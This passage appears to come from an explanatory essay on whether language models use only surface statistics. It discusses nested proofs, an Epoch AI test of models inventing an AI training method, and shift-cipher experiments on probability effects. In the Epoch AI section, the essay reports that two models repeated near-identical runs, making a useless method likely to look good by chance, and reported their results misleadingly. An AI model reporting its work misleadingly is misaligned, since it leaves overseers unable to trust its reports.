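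These results are strong evidence against the claim that models use only surface statistics. Someone could defend the claim by defining "statistics" to include regularities in how assumptions, theorems and methods of proof fit together, as well as patterns in words. The claim might then be true, but it would no longer imply that models lack hierarchical structure.

The results are much weaker evidence about the format inside the network. A model that writes out its work can use the text as an external memory, in principle even as a stack. Even if Klein were right that the residual stream holds only lists, a model could keep track of nested assumptions in that text. The finished proof is nested, but it doesn't record the network's activity while Claude was writing it, so probes and causal interventions are still the better way to investigate the format.

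### A research problem without a proof checker

Williams suggests that the ability to prove such theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. An experiment by the research group Epoch AI gives some reason to take this seriously. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes how the group asked two models to invent a new method for improving a language model after its initial training. The group used a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, as a comparison. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

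GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, adjusted for how much its own method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods it already had access to. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by chance, and both reported their results misleadingly.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but neither matched its result. If the models' main skill were reproducing their training text, it should have helped most here. Astra got the highest score among the models by partly rebuilding the published method, but knowing about the method was not enough to make it work as well as it had in the paper.

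The experiment shows a limit in an ability that grammar tests don't measure. The models had to come up with a good idea, put it into practice and judge it from noisy results, without a program like Lean to tell them whether they had succeeded. Grammar was not the problem with the misleading reports. The experiment also covered only one research problem, and Owen and Bye expect newer models to improve quickly. But doing well in mathematics does not guarantee doing well elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the organisation's own work tasks. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, which had supplied the main ideas for the spanning tree algorithm.

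### When the right answer is an improbable string

Learning to predict text also affects how models perform other tasks. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) looked for these effects using tasks that have exactly one right answer. "Autoregression" means predicting each word from the words before it.

One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the keys" becomes "gur xrlf". To decode it, a person moves every letter back 13 places. The same procedure turns "xrlf gur" into "keys the" just as easily, although "keys the" is much less likely in English. If a model applied the procedure, the probability of the answer would not affect its accuracy.

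*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable sequence of words.

The researchers had predicted this effect from Bayes' rule:

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

If decoding is perfect, the first term on the right is zero for every wrong answer, so the second term doesn't matter. But if a model decodes unreliably, the coded message might favour the right word over a wrong one by only 10 to 1. If the wrong word is 50 times more common in that position, the model will then favour the wrong word by 5 to 1.

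Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should help them decode ciphers more reliably. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests with an early reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. It did much better than earlier models on many tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. It was also more accurate when the answer was more probable in tasks that involved reversing lists of words, decoding Pig Latin and swapping words such as "the" with the word before them.

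They also counted the tokens o1 produced while working towards each answer. It tended to use more when the answer was improbable, and it could also use more on rare versions of a task. For example, it was almost perfect at making acronyms from either the first or the second letters of a list of words, but it needed far more tokens for the second letters, which people rarely use.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why writing out steps did not remove the effect. The steps are themselves text, so the model may drift towards probable wording as it writes them. It may also be more likely to produce reasoning that ends in a plausible answer. These scores are from 2024 and do not show how large the effect is in current models, which are far more capable. A retest would need harder tasks or a count of tokens, because accuracy cannot differ between conditions if a model gets every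 answer right.

### Being influenced by probability and having nothing else

The model o1 must have used the letters of the coded messages in these tests, because it decoded 47 per cent of the improbable ones. A program that ignored the letters and produced likely English would almost never decode an improbable message. It could not reach 47 per cent by luck, since ten words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 can form 10³⁰ sequences. Probability affected how often o1 made mistakes, but the tests do not show that models rely on surface statistics alone.

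A shift cipher is also a poor test of hierarchy because its rule applies to each letter separately, regardless of phrases, so even a complete failure would not show that a model does not represent sentences as trees. A system can also be sensitive to probability and still build a tree for every sentence, as a probabilistic context-free grammar does.

People are sensitive to probability too. They make out predictable words in a noisy room more easily than surprising ones, and they remember a sentence more easily than the same words in random order. Proofreaders miss errors because they see the word they expect. Linguists don't take any of this as evidence that people have no grammar.

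Word frequency and sentence structure can both influence a model's choice of verb. On nested sentences, Chinchilla tended to favour common verb forms such as "hold", but after two example sentences it still usually matched the verb to the right subject.
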